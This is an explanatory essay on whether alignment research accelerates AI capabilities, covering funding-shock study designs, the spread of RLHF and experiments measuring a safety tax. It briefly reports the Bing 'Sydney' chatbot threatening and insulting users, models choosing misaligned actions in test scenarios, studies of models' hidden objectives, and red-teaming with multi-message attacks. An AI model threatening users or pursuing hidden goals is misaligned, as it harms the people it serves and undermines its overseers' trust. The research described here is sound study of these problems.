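No published study appears to have used a change in funding to estimate how alignment research affects capabilities. The grant studies suggest how such a study could work.

The unit of analysis could be an area of capability in a given quarter, such as writing software or answering questions about long documents. Areas are better units than companies because there are more of them. Myers and Lanahan, and separately Azoulay and colleagues, studied areas of research for similar reasons. The treatment would be the amount of alignment research related to each area, measured in money, researchers' time or computing power. The outcome would be performance in the area, adjusted for the computing power used in training, because otherwise the study would mostly measure differences in computing power. The comparison group would be areas that had been improving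 at the same rate but where related alignment research kept its funding.

The basic model would be

ln(capability) = β × ln(alignment pool) + γ × ln(capabilities pool) + area effect + quarter effect + error.

The area effect removes lasting differences between areas, and the quarter effect removes anything that helps every area equally, such as a better chip. If β, the quantity of interest, is 0.1, 10 percent more alignment research raises capability by about 1 percent.

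A funding shock rarely affects all alignment research equally, and a study can use the differences to estimate the effect of funding. *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2023) did this for US government research. It measured how much each firm's technologies overlapped with those of each federal agency, then combined the overlaps with changes in agency budgets caused by events such as wars and the space race. A firm close to NASA's technologies would gain more from the space race than one close to agricultural research. The paper found that 1 percent more exposure to public research raised a firm's productivity by 0.14 to 0.21 percent.

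For an AI version, suppose a funder's collapse cuts interpretability research by 30 percent and robustness research by 10 percent. Work on long documents draws 80 percent of its relevant alignment research from interpretability and 20 percent from robustness, and the shares are reversed for image recognition. The predicted loss is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 percent for long documents and 14 percent for image recognition. If long-document ability then grew by 1.2 percent less than image recognition did, β would be roughly 1.2/12 = 0.1. The shares have to be calculated from data that predate the collapse, since researchers may change subjects afterwards. They could be based on the wording of papers, as in Myers and Lanahan, to avoid relying on citations again.

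Even a precise estimate would apply only to the projects that lost or gained money, which may be less influential than the field's best work. It would also include the effects of whatever the affected researchers did next, so β could be negative if many of them took capabilities jobs. That is the right estimate for a funder deciding whether to stop its grants, but it would be a poor measure of how useful the alignment research itself was to capabilities.

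### Candidate shocks

A useful shock must be large enough to change how much alignment research people do, happen at a clear time, and have a cause unrelated to trends in capabilities.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid allegations of fraud, which had nothing to do with whether alignment research was going well. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had launched only that February and published lists of its public grants, so researchers can identify which grantees were exposed to the collapse. According to Fortune (2022), the fund had pledged $160 million to causes that included a lot of AI safety research, and had promised to give away up to $1 billion a year. Its leaders and advisers resigned together, so the date is also clear.

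The size of the funding loss is harder to estimate. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, but only $30 million of the Future Fund's money was earmarked for AI safety. For comparison, the forum post *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that three leading funders, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, gave about $81 million to AI safety in 2024. A loss of $30 million would have been serious for independent researchers, but other funders may have replaced some of it, and grantees may never have counted on the promised billion dollars. A study should therefore estimate how much alignment research actually stopped, rather than assume that it fell by the amount of the lost grants.

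Anthropic received $500 million of the $530 million total. It does alignment research but also builds frontier models, the most capable ones available, so this part of the shock affected capabilities directly. A study would have to leave Anthropic out of the treated group, which would remove the recipient with the most influence on capabilities. Some of the remaining money funded work such as prizes for spotting dangerous behaviour in neural networks or finding ways to trick them. Researchers could therefore learn little from the collapse about RLHF, which large companies were already using.

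The timing is an even bigger problem, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the same month and money and staff poured into language models. Any area of capability close to alignment research on language models was also close to ChatGPT, so any speedup there after November 2022 could easily hide a slowdown from the lost grants.

Changes to safety teams inside AI companies affect the alignment research that is probably most useful to a company's training staff, but companies make these changes for reasons closely tied to capabilities. OpenAI, for example, announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and disbanded it in May 2024, the same month it released GPT-4o. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to products. If capabilities advanced faster after that, the company's new priorities could explain both the faster progress and the team's closure.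 Opening a team presents the same problem, since a company may open one because it expects its next model to be much more capable. It is also hard to tell how much work stops when a team closes, because its members may continue it in other teams.

Grant funders' cutoffs are more promising. If alignment funders kept the scores they gave to proposals, researchers could compare projects that just received money with those that just missed out, as Azoulay and colleagues did. However, many funders do not rank proposals by a fixed rule, and the comparison is invalid if grant officers can fund favourites that scored below the cutoff. Rejected applicants may also get the same money elsewhere.

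Regulation could provide a much larger shock. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical paper, discusses proposals to move computing power into safety research, including one from the AI Futures Project to require a minimum share for it. Such a rule could affect several companies on the same day. The paper compares taking the computing power from customers with taking it from capabilities research, a choice that would also affect measurement. If companies took it from capabilities research, that alone would slow capabilities, and the study could not easily isolate the effect of the additional safety research. That effect would be easier to measure if companies took it from customers, though lower sales might also reduce later research.

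| Shock | Size | Timing | Independence from capabilities trends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapse of the Future Fund | Large for independent researchers, small for companies | Clear, but the same month as ChatGPT | Strong cause, poor timing |
| Opening or closing of a company safety team | Possibly large, but hard to observe | Public date may differ from the real change | Weak |
| Cutoffs at grant funders | Small for each grant | Clear | Strong if funders follow the scores |
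| Minimum computing share for safety | Potentially large | Clear, if companies do not act early | Depends on the reason for the rule and where the computing power comes from |

### Why the answer would be imprecise

Lucking and colleagues based their main estimate of market value on nearly 30,000 yearly observations of firms. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an effect of plausible size would be very hard to detect.

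To see how hard, suppose that a shock reduced alignment research by 20 percent and that β is 0.1. Capability would end up about 2.2 percent lower. If capability doubled every eight months, this would be a delay of about eight days. Now suppose a study compares three companies that were exposed to the shock with three that were not, and that growth in capability over the period varies between companies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for other reasons. The standard error of the comparison is

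20 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 16 percentage points.

A study usually has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which here would be 46 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take almost 1,600 companies in each group.

Dividing each company's work into areas gives more observations, but less new information than the number of areas would imply, because areas within a company share staff, data and an underlying model. If a shock affects the whole company and results in ten areas have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, those areas provide only as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent observations. Following the companies for longer helps somewhat, but it also leaves more time for other events to affect the results.

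Common shocks reduce the information further. The quarter effects remove changes that help every company equally, but companies gain different amounts from a new chip or a newly published training method. The collapse of one funder is also a single event, however many areas a study includes. Dyèvre had budget changes at many agencies over six decades, but still had to widen his margins of error because firms exposed to the same agencies tend to do well or badly together.

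Secrecy affects almost all the data needed for the study. Companies rarely publish how much they spend on alignment, and outsiders see a model's abilities only when the company releases it, perhaps months after the research that improved them. If random measurement error accounted for half of the variation in the measured alignment pool, the estimate of β would on average be half its true size. Researchers could then conclude that alignment research contributed little to capabilities when the low estimate came mainly from poor measurement. A company that shared its internal records would solve much of this problem, but those records would cover only its own research.

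Studying individual grants would be more realistic than measuring frontier capability directly. Alignment funders could pool their borderline proposals, fund some at random, and check whether capabilities researchers later used methods from each proposal's line of work. If they did so for 12 percent of the funded proposals and 8 percent of the others, a study would need about 880 proposals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many might take several funders many years, and the study would still only count uses of the methods, not estimate how much they sped up capabilities.

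## How RLHF spread and whether it would have come anyway

Another way to study counterfactual acceleration is to reconstruct how a single technique spread, then estimate when developers would have adopted it without alignment research. RLHF is a good case because alignment researchers did much of the early work and most large chatbot developers now use some form of it. Most methods for studying how inventions spread come from agriculture and marketing.

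### Adoption curves

The classic study is about hybrid corn, the crop whose research returns Griliches later estimated. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, examined how the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed grew in different parts of the United States. Almost everywhere it rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. He described this S-shape with a logistic curve:

share(t) = K / [1 + exp(−(a + bt))].

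K is the ceiling, or the share that farmers eventually reach, b is the speed of adoption, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. In *Technology Diffusion*, a review of such studies, Stokey (2020) reports that Griliches used data from 132 districts in 31 states and that the curve explained over 90 percent of the variation in every one.

Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Southern farmers were not necessarily slow to learn, because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s (Griliches, 1960, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*). Seed companies had gone first to the places where they expected the most profit.

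Profit was not the only factor in how hybrid corn spread, though. Agricultural experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin did far more hybrid research than the importance of corn in their states would suggest, and Griliches gives this as one reason hybrids spread north faster than south. Alignment researchers may have done something similar for RLHF by working on it before it was profitable. If so, they would mainly have affected when developers began adopting it, and much less how many eventually did.

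Adoption can also be slow even when an invention works. Stokey describes Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads, which took between 0.9 and 15 years to reach half of the large firms, and 7.8 years on average. Tractors were available in 1910, but few farmers bought one before 1920. A later study attributes much of their eventual spread to rising farm wages, which made horses more expensive to use. Developers likewise had an alternative to RLHF in supervised fine-tuning, where people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. How soon developers would have wanted RLHF depends on how well supervised fine-tuning worked and what it cost.

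### The Bass model

A logistic curve describes when people adopted something without explaining why. Looking back in an NBER publication, Griliches was not entirely happy with a formula in which adoption simply follows the passage of time. The marketing researcher Frank Bass proposed an explanation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on data for eleven products. In his model, people adopt partly on their own initiative and partly because others already have. If F is the share that has adopted, then

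dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The last factor, 1 − F, is the share that has not yet adopted. Each of these people or firms adopts at a rate p whatever others do, plus a rate qF that rises as adoption spreads. So p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. If nobody has adopted at the start, the solution is

F(t) = [1 − exp(−(p + q)t)] / [1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t)].

Setting F to one half and solving for t gives the time by which half have adopted:

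t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q).

As an invented example, suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.9 a year for laboratories adopting RLHF. Half of them would adopt it within ln(32)/0.93 ≈ 3.7 years. If fewer laboratories would have tried RLHF on their own without the early alignment work, so that p was 0.01, half would have adopted it within ln(92)/0.91 ≈ 5.0 years, about 1.2 years later.

| Years since the start | Adopted, p = 0.03 | Adopted, p = 0.01 |
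| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 77% | 51% |
| 7 | 96% | 86% |

Cutting independent adoption by two-thirds lengthens the wait by only a third, because most laboratories in this example copy others. But the formula describes a large population, and few laboratories train large language models. With 20 laboratories, the average wait for the first adopter is 1/(20p), where p is each laboratory's yearly rate of independent adoption. That is 1.7 years if p is 0.03 and 5 years if it is 0.01, so early alignment work would have brought the first use forward by 3.3 years. In a field this small, the result can depend on whether one or two people are interested.

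Estimates of p and q based on when laboratories adopted RLHF could be misleading, because the same S-shape can arise without imitation. *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion* (Van den Bulte and Stremersch, 2003) explains that it also appears if each buyer adopts once a product becomes good or cheap enough, and buyers differ in what they require. Laboratories might have adopted RLHF one after another because their language models became good enough at different times. Fitting the Bass model would then produce a large q even though no laboratory had copied another.

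Van den Bulte and Stremersch therefore compared many adoption curves from 28 countries. The ratio q/p was higher in countries with more unequal incomes, which suggests that differences between buyers matter. It was also higher for products with competing technical standards, where buyers have a reason to wait for others to choose. A similar study in AI would need adoption dates for dozens of techniques.

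Early data are especially unreliable. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) proves that if imitation drives most adoption, nobody can learn the eventual number of adopters until at least two-thirds of the time to the peak in new adoptions has passed. In the example, the peak comes after about 3.7 years, so the wait would be about 2.4 years. *The Bass Diffusion Model does not explain diffusion* fitted the model to mobile phone adoption in six countries and found that changing the period by one year could change the estimates substantially.

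Even a perfect fit would estimate p only in a world where the alignment research took place. The example's value of 0.01, for a world without that research, has to come from other evidence.

### Why capabilities would not be delayed by as much

If RLHF had spread 1.2 years later, capabilities would probably have been less than 1.2 years behind, because developers would still have had better chips, more data and larger models each year. If RLHF raises capability by 10 percent and capability doubles every eight months, as in the earlier example, a developer without RLHF is about 1.1 months behind until it adopts the technique.

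The gap is smaller still if the developer has a substitute. If supervised fine-tuning would have raised capability by 8 percent, the developer is behind by 8 × log₂(1.10/1.08) ≈ 0.2 months, or about six days.

The delay could be much closer to 1.2 years for an ability that requires RLHF and has no substitute. It could also continue after RLHF was eventually adopted, if a worse product attracted less investment in the meantime. Most of the argument about RLHF is over whether this would have happened.

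### From simulated robots to chatbots

RLHF in its modern form dates from June 2017, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) used it to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. People watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and chose the one they preferred. Their choices trained a reward model to predict people's preferences, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then used that model to train the agent. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, even though it is unclear how to write a scoring rule for that task by hand.

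The reward model gives each clip a score r and predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)].

If one option scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a person will prefer the first. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. The formula comes from a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues, whose work from 2012 and 2014 used much simpler tasks, and did not claim to have invented it. They considered their main contribution to be making human feedback practical for deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks.

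The method took longer to reach language models. By Paul Christiano's account, he and Alec Radford built a prototype with language models in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018. The first results came in September 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al.) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The researchers trained it to continue stories in a chosen style, using as few as 5,000 human comparisons, and to summarize texts, using 60,000.

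A model trained only to please a reward model may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives its answer, ρ is the probability that the original model gives the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that is very unlikely under the original model needs a much higher score to outweigh the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, including a 2017 paper that used rewards based on music theory, and trained their model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm. Their method therefore combined alignment work with tools that other researchers had developed for different reasons.

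The summarizer mostly learned to copy whole sentences, perhaps because the people judging it could quickly see that a copied sentence was accurate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) improved the method until people preferred its summaries to human-written ones. Christiano recalls that the method then seemed ready for commercial use, and that some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. This work led to InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022, and then to ChatGPT that November.

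Other laboratories described similar systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic described an assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022, and DeepMind described one called Sparrow that September. Neither came to the technique independently. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had helped found Anthropic, and three of their co-authors had been at DeepMind when they wrote it. Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first work on RLHF for language models, had also moved to DeepMind. Meta, which had fewer such links, released Llama 2 with RLHF in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT.

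### Which later methods depend on RLHF

Developers have since replaced parts of RLHF. In December 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to judge which of two answers is less harmful. These judgments replaced human ones, but the training process was otherwise much the same. Direct preference optimization, which researchers at Stanford introduced in May 2023, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It is derived from the same score and penalty that RLHF uses, so it still depends on RLHF.

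Unlike RLHF, training on checkable answers does not require human preferences, because the reward depends on whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. DeepSeek used this method for its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI launched o1, another reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. The basic idea is older than RLHF for language models. Ziegler and colleagues list work going back to 2015 that trained text systems on automatic scores, such as how closely a translation matched a human one.

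| Later method | What it takes from RLHF | What it could have taken from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI feedback | Reward model, penalty and training process | Little |
| Direct preference optimization | Preference data and the objective | Simple supervised training |
| Training on checkable answers | Mostly practical experience with large models | Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards |

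Practical experience with RLHF may still have helped developers build reasoning models. Those who had used it already had software for running reinforcement learning on large language models and staff who knew how it tends to fail. DeepSeek's algorithm was a variant of PPO, which was commonly used for RLHF. If that experience brought reasoning models forward by several months, RLHF contributed far more to capabilities than its effect on chatbots suggests. But reinforcement learning was already a large field, made famous by its success at checkable tasks such as games, so someone would probably have tried it on mathematics even without RLHF.

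### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

In early 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He had seen it as a first step towards supervising AI on harder tasks, since methods such as debate also have to learn from expensive human judgements. He did not think it had advanced capabilities much. He argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, and that imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to become more important as models improved, but thought this also made it more certain that someone else would have developed it.

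Christiano also expected a small effect on general grounds, because safety researchers were a small fraction of the people in AI and were not trying to speed it up. With so many others already working on capabilities, he argued, a few more people would add less than proportionally to progress. He accepted that this argument could fail in particular cases.

He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language model training put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days, but they are guesses about one person's contribution and don't measure the effect of RLHF as a whole.

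His main critic, whom he calls Oliver, treated ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and Oliver credited RLHF with most of its success because it seemed to be almost the only difference from GPT-3. Oliver also didn't think others were about to do the same, because no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens this point.

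Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, had been trained for conversation, and appeared when few people realized how good language models had become. He expected the public would soon have noticed anyway, perhaps when OpenAI released GPT-4. A better question is therefore how much investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. If investors would have spent the same $10 billion six months later, ChatGPT moved the spending forward and added much less than $10 billion to the total.

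Oliver and Christiano were closer than these positions suggest. Oliver was assuming total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was willing to accept. That increase equals one to two and a half weeks of a year's spending, and Christiano thought it would bring powerful AI forward by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Counting ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated one to four weeks. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building powerful AI than most AI investment does, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

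These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. Oliver attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies an effect of at least four to eight weeks. If Christiano was right that supervised training on good conversations would have produced a similar reaction, RLHF's share was close to zero. Their disagreement about RLHF is mostly about whether a chatbot without it would have been good enough to succeed.

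A commenter pointed out that supervised training may produce answers nearly as good as RLHF's on average, but terrible answers more often. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot may care more about the terrible answers. Shortly afterwards, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, began threatening and insulting users. Oliver accepted another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that the next best method could not produce a viable product. Christiano thought that Microsoft had trained it badly. It repeated itself far more than older models trained without RLHF.

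Sydney is weak evidence, since nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained it. But Oliver was right to look at the worst answers, because a test that compares only average quality could understate how much RLHF helped companies release chatbots.

Another objection to Christiano's position is that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, early research on it did little for safety, just as it did little harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can still be valuable because researchers can start earlier on the problems that come next. This is reasonable, but capabilities research gets the same head start. He conceded that the best argument against his work having had much impact was that most follow-up research did not work well on models as weak as GPT-3, so alignment researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF.

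### Evidence from independent discovery

The best evidence that a technique would have come anyway is that someone else developed it separately at about the same time. A good example for RLHF is *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019). They trained a reward model on 2,500 human ratings of news summaries, then used reinforcement learning to train summarizers to score highly on it. Their best reward model used the same preference formula as the 2017 paper, which they do not cite. They worked at universities in Germany and Israel, and took up the problem because the usual automatic score for summaries often disagreed with human judgement. Ziegler and colleagues published their paper in the same month and call Böhm and Gao's work concurrent.

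Böhm and colleagues also suggested using the idea for translation and dialogue, but they did not fine-tune a large language model. They used a fixed language model to help score the summaries and trained much smaller systems to produce them. Ziegler and colleagues were explicitly interested in larger scale and a wider range of tasks. It is much less certain whether or when an academic group would have moved on to models the size of GPT-3.

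RLHF developed in several steps, and the evidence of independent work gets weaker with each one.

| Step | Alignment researchers' work | Work by others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning a reward from human judgements | Built on earlier methods | Several groups by 2012 |
| Doing this with deep reinforcement learning | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Related methods that learn from demonstrations, 2016 |
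| Training text systems on human judgements | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Translation in 2018, Böhm and colleagues in 2019 |
| Fine-tuning a large language model this way | Ziegler and colleagues, then Stiennon and colleagues | No clear independent case |
| Building a general assistant | InstructGPT, 2022 | Early versions elsewhere came from laboratories with links to the 2017 authors |

If nobody at OpenAI had worked on learning from human preferences, the basic idea would probably have reached language processing at about the same time. There is much less reason to think a commercial assistant would have used it by 2022. The last two steps matter most for capabilities, so this evidence only partly supports Christiano's position.

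A simple model can help judge how much weight to give one concurrent discovery. Suppose other groups would produce the same idea once a year on average. The chance that at least one does so within any given six months is 1 − exp(−0.5) ≈ 39 percent. If the average were once every five years, the chance would be 1 − exp(−0.1) ≈ 10 percent. A concurrent discovery is therefore about four times as likely at the faster rate. This is useful evidence for the faster rate, but someone who had been fairly confident in the slower one should still be unsure which is right.

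A study that searches for independent discoveries should decide in advance which techniques to include, what time window to cover and what counts as the same discovery, because anyone who looks hard enough for a forerunner of a famous technique will usually find one. The window should close soon after the first paper appears, because researchers have no reason to invent a technique they can already read about. A lack of later independent discoveries therefore does not show that nobody else would have made one.

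### Evidence from adoption dates

Internal records of when AI companies began working on RLHF would help more with the later steps. If Christiano is right, laboratories without links to the 2017 authors should have been planning or testing RLHF on large language models before ChatGPT appeared. On Oliver's view, we would expect most of them to have started afterwards, once they had seen from ChatGPT that it was worth the trouble. Publication dates can't settle this, because a company may use a technique for a year before describing it.

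Google had the money, staff and language models to use RLHF, but its published method for training LaMDA, an early 2022 chatbot, was supervised fine-tuning on conversations that people had rated. This example supports Oliver's claim that RLHF was not about to appear everywhere. It also supports Christiano's claim that developers had other ways to make a chatbot, although Google did not release LaMDA widely until after ChatGPT. Internal records might show whether the quality of LaMDA's answers explains the delay.

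It would also help to know how long laboratories usually take to adopt techniques that alignment researchers had no part in. For each technique, researchers would need the date when models became good enough to benefit from it and the date when a laboratory first used it in a product. If the usual gap were 18 months and the gap for RLHF were six months, alignment research might have brought RLHF forward by about a year. The comparison would have to account for how profitable each technique was, as Griliches did for corn, because companies would have adopted a very profitable technique quickly anyway.

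## Tests on models with and without an alignment technique

An experiment can measure how much better an alignment technique such as RLHF makes a model. Adoption dates can't show this, though they can suggest how much sooner developers had RLHF because of alignment researchers. In the experiment, researchers train two copies of one base model, one with the technique and one without it, and give both the same general tasks. Apart from the technique, the copies should get the same data and computing power. The difference in their scores estimates what the technique adds to capabilities or, if the copy trained with it does worse, the safety tax. Model size can't explain this difference because the copies are the same size, but it can explain a correlation between safety and capability scores across different models.

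The result also depends on what training the second copy gets in place of the alignment technique. Suppose a model trained to admit ignorance scores two points higher on a science exam than the untouched base model. If a copy that spent the same time practising ordinary questions also gained two points, the alignment technique added nothing beyond ordinary practice. For measuring counterfactual acceleration, the most useful comparison is with whatever developers would otherwise have used. Two copies trained in the same way can score slightly differently by chance, so careful researchers train several of each.

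### InstructGPT and GPT-4

The best-known test of this kind comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with versions of GPT-3 that had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked the models' answers to others. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then used the rankings for RLHF. Finally, raters compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose prompts had not been used in training.

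The raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 got a carefully chosen prompt with examples of instructions and good answers. In the preference formula that reward models use, 85 percent corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7 and 71 percent to about 0.9, so the prompt closed roughly half of the score gap without any training.

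Raters also preferred InstructGPT to the supervised version about 73 percent of the time, a gap of 1.0. If these gaps can be added together, more than half of the improvement over plain GPT-3 came from RLHF and the rest from imitation. This counts against Christiano's view that imitation worked nearly as well, at least as measured by raters' preferences. But the supervised version learned from about 13,000 prompts, while the reward model used rankings for another 33,000. Spending the ranking budget on more written answers might have narrowed the gap.

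Raters probably didn't prefer InstructGPT only because it had learned their tastes, since contractors who had supplied none of its training data preferred it about as often as those who had. Extra computing power can't explain much of the preference either, since RLHF on the largest model used less than 2 percent as much as GPT-3's original training.

In the same experiment, Ouyang and colleagues found a safety tax, which they call an "alignment tax". RLHF lowered scores on four tests: two of reading comprehension, one of common-sense sentence completion and one of French-to-English translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF stage made all four drops smaller and hardly changed raters' preferences. The resulting model scored higher than GPT-3 on sentence completion but still scored lower on the other three tests.

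OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used exams instead of raters. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from a law school admission test to a sommelier's certificate, before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7 percent before and 74.0 percent after. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, with a gain of 13.4 points in chemistry and a loss of 13.3 in microeconomics. Many of these changes are probably due to chance. On one mathematics contest, for example, a rise from 20 to 32 percent meant three more correct answers out of 25.

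The 28 changes have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, so the standard error of their average is 6.7/√28 ≈ 1.3 points. The data are compatible with an average change anywhere from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three. This rules out a large effect on exam knowledge, but not a small one in either direction.

### Usefulness and knowledge

The InstructGPT and GPT-4 results can both be right, because a model may be able to do something and still not do it when asked. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for a short story, in French, about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and a list of writing exercises is a plausible continuation of a writing exercise. It could also write stories, but users had to work harder to get them.

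OpenAI's exam test largely removed this difficulty. Each multiple-choice prompt included solved questions, which showed the base model what to do. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers, because its method of getting them probably favours a model that follows instructions. The exams therefore measured the model's knowledge with carefully prepared prompts, while InstructGPT's raters mostly judged the output an ordinary customer would get.

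Which outcome to use depends on how alignment research is supposed to speed up capabilities. If the concern is that better products attract investment, raters' preferences are the better measure, and RLHF had a large effect on them. Exam scores are more relevant if the concern is that RLHF gives models new knowledge or reasoning ability. RLHF had almost no effect on those scores, so they miss most of what made it valuable to OpenAI.

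Neither test covers long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. These tasks now matter more than exams for judging whether AI can speed up AI research. They require both knowledge and reliable instruction-following, and a model that ignores one instruction may fail the whole task. RLHF could therefore have a large effect on agents' performance even if it had none on exam scores.

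### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly add a new safety technique to models or training recipes that already include something like RLHF. The clearest example of a safety tax is in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. One model was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text. Another was trained on the same amount plus about 1 percent more in synthetic documents, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

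The researchers asked both models to choose between two actions in invented scenarios. The model trained without the synthetic documents chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained with them chose it 9 percent of the time. On scenarios from sources that the synthetic documents did not cover, the rates were 40 and 6 percent. The researchers then gave both models the same further training in conversation and safety, and tested them on seven general benchmarks. The model trained without the documents averaged 49 percent, and the model trained with them averaged 45 percent. Two other versions, which took less compute because they were trained on the documents only near the end, averaged 47 percent.

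Some of the losses on individual tests were large, although Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. Scores on easy science questions and on everyday physical reasoning each fell by 11 points when the documents appeared throughout training. Both late versions dropped from 53 to 47 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where the researchers describe results as largely consistent. Part of these drops may be due to chance, because the researchers did not have the computing time to repeat the training runs, each of which took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. The order of the training data also differed between some of the models.

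*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to report its own hidden objectives and found no tax. The model's scores did not change significantly on three hard tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), the 2025 AIME mathematics contests and Humanity's Last Exam. A big loss on Humanity's Last Exam is unlikely because the sample had 1,000 questions. The AIME result is weaker evidence because the contests have only 30 problems a year, so a model could lose several points without the change being significant.

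The same method can give different results on different models. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that repeatedly attacks a model, trains it on the attacks that succeeded and keeps the best update. They tested it on four models. The training did not include a type of attack spread over several messages, but the average success rate of that attack still fell from 86 to 31 percent. The table gives the change in general scores, in percentage points.

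| Model | GPQA-Diamond (science) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +3.0 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | −5.1 | −3.3 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +1.0 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| Safin-1 | +1.5 | +2.3 | −1.8 |

Ministral showed a safety tax, scoring lower on all three tests. Safin gained on science and knowledge, and the other two models had mixed results. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so Qwen's gain was six questions and Ministral's loss was ten, each from a single run. The small drop in instruction following is more convincing because it occurred in all four models. It might have been larger without the selection rule, which rejected any update that reduced this ability by more than a set amount on a separate validation test.

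The gains may not come from the safety training. ReSI's training data can include ordinary instructions and solved mathematics problems to protect a model's general abilities, and training on this ordinary data could itself raise scores. Zheng and colleagues compared each trained model with the original, not with a copy trained only on the ordinary data, so their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the safety training.

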